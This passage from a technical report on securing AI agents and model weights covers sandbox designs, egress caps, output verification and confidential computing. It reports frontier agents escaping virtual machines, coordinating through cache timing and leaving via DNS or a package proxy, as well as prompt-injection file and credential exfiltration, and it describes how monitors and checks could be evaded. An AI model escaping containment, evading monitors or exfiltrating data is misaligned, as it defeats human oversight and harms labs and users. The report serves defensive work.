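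This time the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence that the monitors work than the replay was, because nobody had planned the escape. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and added blocking at two independent layers.

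Training resumed on October 1, with frontier models cut off from the live internet. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously attack the containment. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, these agents found ways out of the virtual machines meant to hold them and a way to signal each other through the timing of a processor's memory cache. OpenAI fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and added checks for agents that try to collaborate. Testers with only weaker models might have missed these weaknesses.

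## Isolating the code that an agent runs

The programs an agent starts must use system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to get files, memory and network connections. The kernel controls the whole machine, so if it mishandles a call, the program that made the call may be able to take over the machine. Choosing a sandbox largely means deciding which kernel the agent's code can call and what separates that kernel from everything else.

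Without a sandbox, the software running the agent starts each command as an ordinary process on its own machine. In a talk covered by The Stack, an OpenAI engineer named Bhardwaj explained that this is the fastest arrangement because the code runs almost natively, and argued that microVMs were clearly better than containers or gVisor for untrusted code.

### Where each sandbox puts its boundary

A sandbox's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. A smaller base has fewer places where one mistake lets the agent escape. Every option below relies on the processor as well as the parts listed.

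| Option | Boundary | Trusted computing base | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel, which the agent's code calls directly | The whole host kernel, the container software and its settings | A little speed |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A program that handles system calls in place of the host's kernel | gVisor and the parts of the host kernel it still uses | Slower file reads and new connections |
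| MicroVM (Firecracker, Kata) | The virtual machine monitor, which supplies simulated devices | The monitor and the host kernel's virtualisation code | A kernel to boot for each job, and less visibility from outside |
| Separate confidential virtual machines (Airlock) | Hardware and firmware that isolate two virtual machines from each other and from the host | The firmware and everything in the machine that enforces policy | Much lower bandwidth, and special hardware |

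A container gives an agent its own view of the machine's files, processes and network, with little loss of speed. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs in two separate containers exchanged data at a rate within 13 percent of their rate without containers. But containers share the machine's kernel, and one flaw in it can expose all of them. Red Hat (2026) describes two flaws from that year that affect anyone running agents in containers, and a very short script can reliably exploit one of them. It concludes that no single sandbox technology deals with both kinds of flaw.

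Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also shares the host's kernel. It uses macOS and Linux features that restrict a single process, so the agent can write only inside its workspace and has no network access by default. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, this reduced requests for the user's permission by 84 percent. The change removed little oversight, since users had been approving about 93 percent of requests.

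gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It intercepts the agent's system calls, so a malicious call has to get past gVisor before it can harm the host's kernel. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, estimates what this costs a healthcare technology company that runs nine agents: 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection, and 20 to 40 percent on sequential file reads. The company's agents wait 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each response from the model, so they barely notice the delay. A job that compiles a large program would probably suffer more.

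A microVM gives the agent its own kernel. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) explains that an agent that completely takes over this kernel must still break through the virtual machine monitor to reach the host. Amazon runs its cloud customers' code in Firecracker microVMs. Kata Containers also gives each workload its own small kernel.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, uses a full virtual machine, which caused two problems. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and any failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the program that directs the agent outside and left only code execution inside. The second problem was that customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can now retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

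According to Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*, Docker, whose software made containers popular, recommends them for lightweight packaging. It recommends microVMs for autonomous programs that need extensive powers but cannot be trusted with the host. Anthropic also considers who is supervising the agent. It gives Cowork a stronger boundary than Claude Code because office workers usually can't judge whether a command is safe, while developers often can.

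The evidence on how far to trust a virtual machine is mixed. In Anthropic's products, standard hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor held, while the company's own additions failed. But OpenAI's attacking agents escaped from virtual machines. OpenAI's evidence is the better guide to what a frontier model could do if it tried to escape, because it comes from a deliberate attack with a great deal of computing power, while Anthropic's comes mostly from ordinary use.

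AI models are also getting better at carrying out attacks. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute of models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Performance on multi-step attacks kept rising as the models used more computing power, and the best run completed 22 of 32 steps in an attack on a corporate network. Labs have released considerably stronger models since then.

Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* describes OpenAI's use of restricted containers, as well as the microVMs and network limits it introduced after July. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026), OpenAI reported that its attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. That is encouraging, but outside evaluators had not verified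 all the fixes, according to Diario TI. A microVM is a reasonable minimum for an agent with strong hacking skills, but operators should plan for the microVM to fail.

### Airlock

Researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft published Airlock in November 2026. It assumes that the agent will take over its virtual machine, including the kernel, and that the host may also be hostile.

Most agent systems have a supervisor, a program that checks the agent's requests against a policy and logs them. If the supervisor runs on the host, an agent that breaks into the host can change the policy and the logs. Putting the agent and the supervisor in one confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host cannot read or alter, protects the supervisor from the host but not from the agent. Airlock therefore uses two confidential machines, one for each. Confidential computing can also protect model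 weights.

The arrangement works as follows:

1. The user lists the network addresses the agent may contact and the files it may read or write, and supplies any credentials. The supervisor's machine, called the Airlock VM, holds all of this.
2. As the machines start, firmware checks that each is running the software the other expects. It then sets aside memory that only these two can use and removes any memory the agent's machine shares with the host. Neither the agent nor the host can undo this while the machines run.
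3. When the agent opens a connection, its request travels through the shared memory to the supervisor. If the policy allows the connection, the supervisor opens it from the Airlock VM's own network interface and relays the data.
4. File requests take the same route, because the agent's machine has no disk of its own. The Airlock VM checks each request and serves the file.
5. When one machine has work for the other, it signals through the firmware. With the host relaying the signals, a round trip took a median of 38.5 microseconds. Without the host, it took 9.9.

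The host still decides when each machine runs, so it can slow or stop them. It no longer handles the agent's files or messages.

A program in the Airlock VM also keeps an audit trail of the policies in force, decisions about files, and network connections. It links each record to the previous one with a cryptographic hash and sends copies to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Each new HTTPS connection waits until the ledger has stored its record. The program sends file records in batches, every two seconds by default. If an attacker takes over the Airlock VM, the records already in the ledger survive, but the last few seconds of file accesses, DNS lookups and unencrypted web requests may be lost, and anything the VM records after the takeover can't be trusted as evidence.

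Abdollahi and colleagues report that file performance fell by less than 15 percent and that the delay for small messages rose by less than 15 percent. The file figure excludes small writes that must reach the disk before the program continues, which took 2.5 times as long. Very short messages were slightly faster than in the ordinary arrangement, but bandwidth between the agent and its supervisor fell by 51 to 70 percent.

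Agents spend most of their time waiting for a model, so this overhead has less effect on the total time a task takes. The researchers ran 12 tasks six times each with GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, through the public API. The average task took 85.7 seconds without Airlock and 91.4 seconds with it, or 7 percent longer. The audit trail raised the average to 95.0 seconds, mostly because connections had to wait for the ledger. These averages are rough, since an agent may take a different number of steps each time. Disk-heavy tasks, for example, finished 4 percent faster with Airlock, although it does nothing to speed them up.

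The test hardware is a larger limitation. Airlock needs Arm processors with confidential-computing features, and none was commercially available. The researchers instead measured speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a cheap development board that imitates those features in software, and used a separate emulator to check that the system worked. They expect lower overhead on chips that have the features in hardware. Completely hiding the signals from the host will also require a newer Arm interrupt controller. Intel and AMD versions remain future work.

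The researchers also did not test Airlock by having a capable model attack it. They argue for its security from its design, assuming that the hardware, firmware and Airlock VM software are sound. The prototype adds about 12,600 lines of code, some of it in those trusted parts, and the failure at Anthropic was in new code of this kind. Formal proofs could eventually reduce the risk of such failures in some components.

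Airlock's guarantees do not cover physical attacks, denial of service or some covert channels, such as timing signals between an agent and a hostile host. A separate system is needed to protect the stored files against tampering. The guarantees also do not cover misuse of services the agent is allowed to contact, so Airlock would not by itself have blocked the route OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, which went through a package service on the approved list.

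### Files, tools and credentials

The simplest way to limit the damage from an escape or a mistake is to give the agent less access. Cowork users choose which folder the agent can see, and can make it read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The software has to resolve shortcuts before it checks a path, because a shortcut inside an approved folder can point to a file outside it. Tools need similar limits, since an agent that can only read a database is much safer to deploy than one that can change it. Anthropic warns that the owner of a remote tool can change how it behaves after the user has approved it, whereas a user can inspect a local tool and keep it at a fixed version.

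Credentials should stay outside the sandbox. Maiti found 12 API keys in one agent's shell settings, and another agent's credentials in a file that every user on the machine could read. The remedy was a small proxy beside each agent. The agent sends requests without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards them to the outside service. Airlock gives the agent fake credentials, and the supervisor replaces them with real ones only in requests to approved addresses.

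An agent can't reveal credentials it never holds. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a malicious prompt that looked like routine work, and Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. A proxy can instead hold the credentials and add them to the agent's requests. The agent could still misuse the proxy, so the proxy has to restrict where requests go, how large they are and how often the agent can make them. Some websites may also repeat a credential in their response, which would expose it to the agent.

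Any service that several sandboxes share is part of the boundary around all of them. After the July incident, OpenAI kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Its attacking agents found flaws that gave them limited internet access in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Engineers should examine a logging server that agents can reach as closely as they examine the sandbox.

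Starting a fresh machine for each job prevents one job from leaving files or altered settings for the next. Anthropic's chat service does this for each session in which Claude runs code. A fresh machine is less convenient, since the user loses installed programs and settings unless the machine's image already contains them. Saving the agent's memory between sessions restores the convenience but also preserves any malicious instructions the agent has picked up.

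### Installing packages during a training run

Suppose a lab is training a coding agent on tasks that need software libraries its sandbox lacks. The agent fetches these libraries from a package proxy, a server that downloads them from public registries and keeps copies.

In a bad configuration, each agent runs in a container that can connect only to a proxy, but the proxy accepts administrative requests from any agent and can connect to any website. All the jobs share one login that can write to the proxy as well as read from it, and nobody monitors the traffic because the proxy is an internal service. A flaw in the proxy could let agents escape containment, as in July 2026. Even without a flaw, agents could leave each other messages through the proxy. Replacing the container with a microVM would not prevent either.

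In a better configuration, each job starts in a new microVM whose image already contains the common libraries. When the job ends, the lab destroys the microVM and any cache the job could change. The job can download additional packages but cannot upload anything. It has its own read-only credential, which a program outside the microVM adds to the job's requests.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recommends that the lab block the administrative, configuration and login-renewal functions of the proxy that a job never needs, and let the proxy connect only to the registries it serves. A separate firewall is the best place to enforce the second limit, because an agent that took over the proxy could remove a limit set on the proxy itself. Normal package traffic varies little, so staff can set alerts for long connections, bulk outbound transfers, repeated requests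 for missing packages and any administrative request. GitLab also advises treating every internal service that untrusted code can reach as though it were exposed to the internet.

A stricter lab would copy the approved libraries into offline storage before training starts, so that a flaw in the package server could not give the agent a route to the outside network. Tasks that need a missing library would fail until staff added it. OpenAI has done something similar with the web, building an offline collection of stored pages in which its models can practise browsing.

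Engineers can build all of this without frontier model access, and can check the settings with a simple script that tries every forbidden request.

### How many people run agents without a sandbox

Many people who use coding agents on their own computers may have no sandbox. In Prasakis's survey of 68 such users, 42 (62 percent) were not using one. Of those, 35 had never used one and 7 had stopped.

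The evidence is weak. Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a Zurich startup group and Georgia Tech forums, and treats the results as anecdotal. Even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A third of the respondents worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis thinks sandbox use is probably lower among users in general. However, 7 of the 35 who had "never" used a sandbox also said that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient. If they were relying on it, the survey overstates how many people have no protection. The survey supports the claim that going without a sandbox is common, but not a precise figure, and it provides no evidence about practice inside frontier labs.

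Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had not considered it and 11 didn't know of a good option. Current and former users complained most about setting everything up again, getting network connections to work and sharing files.

Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, to address these complaints. It opens the user's current folder automatically, which is convenient but lets an agent read, change or delete anything in it. It also keeps the credentials for Claude outside the sandbox and can block all internet traffic except to Anthropic's API. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 of 23 tests of convenience features, while three other products each passed 12. Prasakis designed and ran the tests, which did not measure security, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

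### Who builds the sandboxes

Outside firms supply complete sandboxes as well as the parts that labs use to build their own. Docker sells sandboxes to companies that run many agents, and E2B and Vercel rent out microVMs in the cloud. Nvidia's OpenShell, which Airlock adapts, sends every outbound connection through a proxy that checks its destination. Firecracker comes from Amazon and gVisor from Google, though Google is not clearly an outside firm.

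Labs build much of what surrounds these parts. Anthropic runs Cowork on virtualisation software from Apple and Microsoft but designed the file permissions and network proxy itself. It has also published the code of Claude Code's sandbox. OpenAI designs its own cloud of sandboxes, but some of its expertise came from outside, since it hired Bhardwaj, who had previously developed the open-source microVM sandbox Arrakis.

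This division of work leaves labs to write many of the connections between standard parts, and Anthropic's failures occurred in those connections. An outside firm could build and test them for many customers, but it would need to know how each lab's agents use files, credentials and internal services. Buyers would also need enough information to judge the result. Willison (2026) complains that makers rarely document sandbox products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, and praises Anthropic's account as an exception. A vendor could fix this without a lab's help by publishing its product's trust assumptions and the services the sandbox can reach.

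## Limiting what can leave the network

Egress controls restrict what may leave a network, where it may go and how fast. Unlike a sandbox, which confines one agent's code, they cover every machine behind them, including the servers that hold the weights. They can keep working after an intruder or a model has taken over one of those servers. Operators usually start with firewall rules, which cost little, and reserve physical limits and complete disconnection for their most valuable systems.

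### Firewall rules, proxies and matched replies

An operator first sets the firewall to deny outbound traffic by default. It then drops every outgoing connection that no rule permits, so a forgotten service has no route out. A server that only runs a model may need only one permitted connection, to the API server that relays customers' requests. The default also has to cover background services, because the agent that got out of OpenAI's training environment in September 2026 went through the DNS server.

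The operator then lists approved destinations. Each entry permits everything the destination's owner lets users do there, which may be more than the operator intended. For example, Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed web traffic only to listed domains, including Anthropic's own API. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how the security firm Prompt Armor exploited this by making the agent upload the user's files to Anthropic under the attacker's API key, so that the attacker could collect them later.

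A proxy can close this gap because it can read the request as well as the address. It could reject any API key except the user's own. The NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests further checks, such as whether traffic matches its declared format and whether its volume is unusual. However, a proxy must decrypt encrypted traffic to read it, so it handles secrets that an intruder would want. It is also complicated software, like the package service that OpenAI's agents broke into in July.

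Servers that run a model can follow a stricter rule, because they should send only replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) recommends that such a server send a message only in answer to a request. An intruder on the server then can't start a transfer unless someone outside sends requests, through accounts that the lab can identify, limit and close. An accomplice with many accounts could still receive stolen data hidden in ordinary-looking replies.

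### Deriving a bandwidth cap

An intruder who controls the machines that enforce these rules can switch them off, but a physical cap on outgoing data, like the one in the SL5 draft, would remain in force. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in February 2024, argues that a link fast enough to carry a model's replies may be too slow to copy files as large as its weights.

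Let S be the size of the weights in bytes, c the factor by which a thief can compress them, and r the outbound rate in bytes per second. The thief has to send S/c bytes, so copying takes at least

T = S / (c × r)

The true time is longer if the thief gets only part of the link.

One trillion parameters at one byte each occupy 1 terabyte. At 1 megabyte per second, copying them takes 11.6 days. A thief who compresses them tenfold needs about 28 hours.

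To set the cap, the lab chooses T and solves for r = S / (c × T). A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so at a cap of about 32 kilobytes (kB) per second, uncompressed weights would take a year to leak. The choice of a year depends on how long the lab expects the model to stay valuable. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a model leaked over months or years may no longer be worth having by the time the leak is complete.

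The cap has to cover all exits combined. If ten sites hold the same weights and each has its own cap of 32 kB per second, a thief can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in about five weeks.

Redwood Research suggests using cables that physically cannot carry more than the permitted rate, and several independent devices that count the bytes. An optical splitter can give each device its own copy of the signal. The devices don't need an internet connection, because staff can read the totals from an attached display.

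A token, the word fragment that a model reads and writes, takes up roughly 4 bytes as text, so a cap of 32 kB per second lets through about 8,000 tokens per second. Redwood Research cites a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day. That is about 1.5 million tokens, or 6 MB, per second, nearly 200 times the cap. If a tenth of it came from OpenAI's best model, as Redwood assumes, that model would produce about 20 times the cap. These figures date from early 2024, and output has almost certainly grown since.

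A cap this tight is therefore impractical for a large public service that sends plain text. It is more realistic for a model that works mostly on the lab's own research, because much of its output can stay inside the network. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have this case in mind for SL5.

### Compression as a planning figure

The value of c is the hardest to choose because it depends on what a thief can do after the theft. Unlike a lab, which needs a compressed model that still runs fast, a thief can accept one that needs retraining before it works.

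In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a little over one bit per parameter, which they describe as 16-fold compression. After retraining, the model scored 54.9 percent on a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. They put the upper end of the compression range at 100-fold. An earlier workshop paper, Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, gave 16-fold as the maximum.

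These ratios are relative to weights stored at 16 bits each. For a lab that stores weights at 8 bits each, the ratios are half as large.

| Planning figure | c for one-byte weights | Time to copy 1 TB at 1 MB/s | Cap for one year | Plain-text tokens per second under that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 11.6 days | 32 kB/s | 7,900 |
| 4 bits per weight, which RAND considers usable | 2 | 5.8 days | 16 kB/s | 4,000 |
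| 16-fold, measured on a small model | 8 | 35 hours | 4 kB/s | 990 |
| 32-fold, used in Brown and colleagues' theft scenario | 16 | 17 hours | 2 kB/s | 500 |
| 100-fold, their upper estimate | 50 | 5.6 hours | 0.6 kB/s | 160 |

The evidence gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. For the largest model they examined, Brown and colleagues measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not fully evaluate the model's abilities. A 7-billion-parameter model also fared worse than the small one. Its score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 percent at about sevenfold compression, although it received only a twentieth as much retraining. Still, a cap built into hardware may have to last for years, and the published figure has already risen, so a lab would be prudent to plan for c = 16 and check what would happen at c = 50.

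The lab could also try to make its weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues tested this and gained only 3 to 10 percent, which hardly changes the cap.

The kind of output a service sends also affects how quickly a thief could extract a model's weights. In Brown and colleagues' scenario, a thief controls 200,000 of a service's 100 million daily users and can use a tenth of the data those accounts receive. The target is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. If users receive only text, their formula gives 6,000 days for the uncompressed weights and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If each user also receives one image a day, the times fall to 118 days and less than 4 days. A lab can avoid this by generating images, speech and video on separate machines, so that only text has to cross the boundary around its most valuable weights.

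### Making legitimate output smaller

Defenders can compress too. Redwood Research proposes splitting the service between two datacenters:

1. The outer datacenter receives a customer's request, gives it a number and passes it to the inner one, which is the only place that holds the protected weights.
2. The inner datacenter generates the reply. It then encodes the reply against the predictions of a weaker model, so that words the weaker model would have expected take up almost no space.
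3. The outer datacenter, which has its own copy of the weaker model, decodes the reply and sends it to the customer.

A thief who broke into the outer datacenter would get only the weaker model.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such compression can go. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, trained versions of a small open-weight model on different topics and picked a version to suit each prompt. This reduced replies to about a tenth of their size without losing a word. The replies started at about 2 bytes per token, so they ended at less than 2 bits per token, or roughly a twentieth of the size of plain text. A cap of 32 kB per second could then carry about 150,000 tokens per second, which happens to match the 2024 estimate for OpenAI's best model.

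Asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible lowered the ratio to between 0.03 and 0.04 on competition mathematics problems. The customer then receives the shorter answer, which may be fine for a calculation but less so for teaching material.

The researchers' most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model drafts an answer, asks a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and uses the replies to revise the draft. On easier tests, this corrected 23 to 72 percent of the problems that the small model had failed and the strong one had solved. On harder tests, it corrected 7 to 38 percent.

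Much of that improvement came from asking the questions rather than from the strong model's answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the small model corrected 7.9 percent of such problems with the strong model's help and 6.5 percent when it answered its own questions. The strong model also had the correct solutions, which it would not have in real use. The ten-bit method is therefore not yet a substitute for sending the answer. The tenfold lossless compression looks usable now.

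One engineering problem remains for the lossless method. Both datacenters have to reproduce the weaker model's calculations exactly, and tiny numerical differences between machines can make a reply impossible to decode.

These savings also matter for a more ambitious cap, which limits the total data the lab sends out over the model's whole life. If that total is smaller than the compressed weights, a thief can never upload all of them. A Redwood Research post gives the example of a model with 100 TB of weights that writes 800 trillion tokens, enough for a short book for every person on Earth. That text would take up 10 TB at 0.1 bits per token, but 100 TB, as much as the weights, at 1 bit per token. The post's small experiment got below 1 bit per token but suggested that reaching 0.1 would need further measures. Its author estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply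 force thieves to attempt a physical break-in, and about a 60 percent chance that they would be a useful layer of defence.

### Checking that replies came from the model

The lab can also reduce the share of its traffic that a thief can use. An early proposal, Karvonen's *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, was to have a language model flag replies to which it assigns low probability. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) point out that a careful attacker can hide data in text that still looks natural. They propose a stricter test of whether the model would have written exactly that reply.

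A model picks each token partly by chance, but the chance comes from a starting number called a seed. The test works because the model nearly always picks the same token again when it has the same prompt, seed and software. In the researchers' experiments, only about 2 percent of tokens could vary, mainly because chips round numbers differently when they add them in a different order.

The API server logs each request and reply along with its seed. A separate verification server reruns a random sample of the requests and calculates how likely the model was to choose each token in the reply. Hiding data in a reply requires changing some tokens, and most changes produce tokens the model was very unlikely to choose. To avoid detection, a thief has to change tokens only in the few places where honest runs also differ.

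The researchers tested this on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, the check left an undetected thief less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. If a service sends 1 TB a day, stealing a 1 TB model could take one day without the check, but would take more than 200 days with it. OpenAI was sending 6 MB per second in 2024, and the same reduction would leave a thief about 31 kB per second. That is almost exactly the one-year cap, without slowing any customer's replies. But a thief who could compress the weights eightfold would need only about six weeks.

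The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1 percent in one place and as 0.01 percent in another. For replies of 500 tokens, the first rate would mean up to five false flags per reply, and the second about one in every 20 replies. In either case, the security team would have to look for patterns across many replies, and the researchers leave each lab to decide how to combine the flags.

Checking a reply takes less compute than generating it, because the verification server reads the finished text in one pass, which uses the hardware roughly three to five times as efficiently. The server can also check only a random sample of replies. If 1 percent of replies carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of about 12,500 has the same chance of including at least 100. The server still has to recognise the stolen data in the replies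 it samples.

The 200-fold figure holds only if the intruder cannot alter the logs, predict which replies the server will check or choose the seeds. It also excludes covert channels, such as varying the delay before each reply. An intruder may be able to smuggle more data out of a busy commercial service than the laboratory tests suggest. When the researchers sent the same prompt and seed to an OpenAI model 1,000 times, the replies diverged at about 5 percent of the points they examined, compared with 0.2 percent for an open-weight model on their own machines.

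### Data diodes and air gaps

A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. A common design is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so no software fault can reverse the flow. Redwood Research expects far more data to enter a model's datacenter than to leave it. Diodes could carry prompts, training data and software in, leaving one narrow outbound cable to guard, though the Redwood post's author was unsure how easy this would be.

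The main inconvenience of a diode is that it blocks the receiver's confirmation of each delivery, which ordinary network software relies on. Engineers therefore have to put special software on both sides and send extra data so that the receiver can repair errors. A diode also does not stop harmful material from coming in.

An air gap removes all connections to outside networks. Thiergart and colleagues require one around the whole SL5 network. They allow the network to extend to several sites over encrypted cables if each link has at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. They list as an open question whether such links can withstand attack by a determined state.

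The rules for Weight Enclaves are stricter. Each enclave stays within one physical facility, and no network connects one enclave directly to another. Transfers that exceed an enclave's outbound cap go on encrypted physical media, such as a disk that staff carry between sites.

The draft leaves each lab to set its own cap. To stay under it, a lab can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or have the protected model send out only an experiment plan for less capable models outside to carry out.

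Neither a cap nor an air gap protects against someone who walks out with the data. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB, so these controls depend on searches and supervision at the door.

### What labs have done and what it costs them

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced limits on outbound bandwidth as part of ASL-3, the company's standard for models that need stronger protection. The accompanying report describes the limits as preliminary and more experimental than the other new controls, and gives no figure for them. Anthropic expected to tighten them over time until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being noticed. It also saw them as preparation for possibly moving the weights to air-gapped networks.

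To set limits on outbound data, Anthropic's engineers had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which also helped the company detect and respond to intrusions. A lab can get this benefit long before its limits are tight enough to stop someone from stealing model weights. The ASL-3 standard does not cover insiders with access to the weights or states that specifically target Anthropic, so the announcement is not evidence that the limits would stop them.

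Much of the burden of tighter limits falls on researchers. Interpretability researchers, for example, study a model's internal numbers, which take up far more space than its text. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers of 2 bytes for every token, exporting the numbers for a single token would take about a minute at 32 kB per second. The researchers therefore have to run their analysis inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only tested code with an approved signature to run there, so every new experiment would have to wait for testing and approval. Redwood Research suggests giving approved researchers their own servers beside the inner datacenter, with a separate limit on what leaves those servers.

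The cap slows training across several sites even more. The sites have to exchange updates regularly, and a full update can be about as large as the weights, so a cap that makes stealing the weights take a year would make sending an update take about a year too. Carrying a 1 TB disk between sites every day would move an average of 11.6 MB per second, over 360 times the cap, but each update would arrive hours late. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by disk as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, and accept that training across sites may be infeasible under their rule. A lab that already trains across several datacenters would have a strong reason to resist the rule.

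### Which parts need the model

Like the cap, the firewall rules and diodes pass the substitution test. The planning figure c is a partial exception, because some models compress better than others. The lab can measure c on its own weights and give an outside firm only the result.

Work on compressing a model's replies needs examples of those replies, which any paying customer can get. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues ran their experiments on Anthropic's models through its API and trained their compressor on public chat records.

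Output checking requires the model itself. Outsiders can write the software and test it on open-weight models, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues did, but the threshold for an alarm depends on how much honest replies vary on the lab's own model, chips and software. The verification server also needs a full copy of the weights, so the lab must protect it as carefully as the servers it checks. An outside firm running the verification server would need full access to the frontier model, and most labs would probably prefer to run it themselves.

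## Protecting weights inside servers and chips

Limits on outgoing data slow a thief who already has a readable copy of the weights. Encryption inside the servers can keep the thief from getting one. But an accelerator has to multiply the actual numbers to produce an answer, so the lab must decrypt the weights somewhere. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), methods for computing on data without decrypting it are not yet fast or scalable enough for AI models.

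Confidential computing restricts who can read the decrypted weights. It puts them in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from all other software, including the operating system's kernel. The hardware also disables debugging tools inside the TEE and can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running there.

### The route from storage to the chip

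| Where the weights are | Who might read them | What can stop that |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Cloud staff, or a thief who copies the files | Encryption, with the key kept elsewhere |
| The host processor's memory | Anyone who controls the operating system | A TEE that receives the key only after attestation |
| The link between processor and accelerator | Someone with a recording device on the link | Encryption of the link |
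| The accelerator's memory | The host, a neighbouring chip or someone probing the hardware | Access controls and tamper protection |
| The links between accelerators | Someone tapping a cable, or another customer's chip | Encryption between chips |

Weights are least protected in the accelerator's memory, where they stay for as long as the service runs. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that even Nvidia's confidential-computing chips hold the weights there unencrypted and rely on access controls to keep other software out. Encrypting this memory would be too slow because the accelerator reads weights from it at every step of producing an answer.

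### Releasing the key only to approved software

Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, worked with Anthropic on a design for running a model this way. They published it in June 2025 as a set of principles and a reference design, not as a description of a system that Anthropic runs. The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, the network and the storage. It works as follows:

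1. The lab encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays inside a key management service, and puts the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage.
2. As the server starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of software, from the startup code to the program in the TEE. This is measured boot. It often accompanies secure boot, in which the machine refuses to run startup software without a valid signature.
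3. A program on the host starts the TEE and passes it the encrypted weights.
4. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the public key and the software fingerprints.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software. If they match, it decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the TEE's public key.
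6. The TEE recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

The host relays all these messages but cannot read the data key or the weights.

The program inside the TEE has to be model-agnostic. Other parties need to inspect its code, so the lab can't write a secret architecture into it without revealing it. Instead, the architecture arrives encrypted along with the weights, and the same program can load many different models.

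The lab also has to decide where to run the key service. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the lab's administrator account could change the service's rules and use it to decrypt the weights. Running the service on the lab's own machine avoids this, but the lab then has to protect the keys itself, secure the connection to the cloud and write software that checks attestations correctly, which is hard.

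The remaining option is to run the key service inside a TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively making this mandatory. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the lab might have to keep one running continuously to hold the key. Wherever the service runs, the lab should log every request to decrypt weights. For its riskiest models, it could also keep the service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

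### How the design can fail

Attestation shows that an approved program is running, but not that the program is safe. If engineers find a flaw in an old version and forget to remove that version from the approved list, an attacker can start it, let it obtain the key and then exploit the flaw. Similarly, if a key service accepts a TEE in debugging mode, whoever runs the debugger can read the weights.

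An attacker could also tamper with the computers that build the program, so that the source code looks harmless but the finished program leaks the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source code separately and check that they get identical files. They also recommend removing every software library the program doesn't need, because a bug in any included library could let an attacker run code inside the TEE.

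The design protects weights only during inference. If the lab keeps an unencrypted backup, or leaves the original weights on a training server, a thief can steal that copy without breaching the TEE. For the most dangerous models, the paper suggests either destroying the unencrypted copy once the encrypted one is ready or training the model inside a TEE from the start, which would keep the weights out of reach even of the lab's own staff.

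### Extending protection to the accelerator

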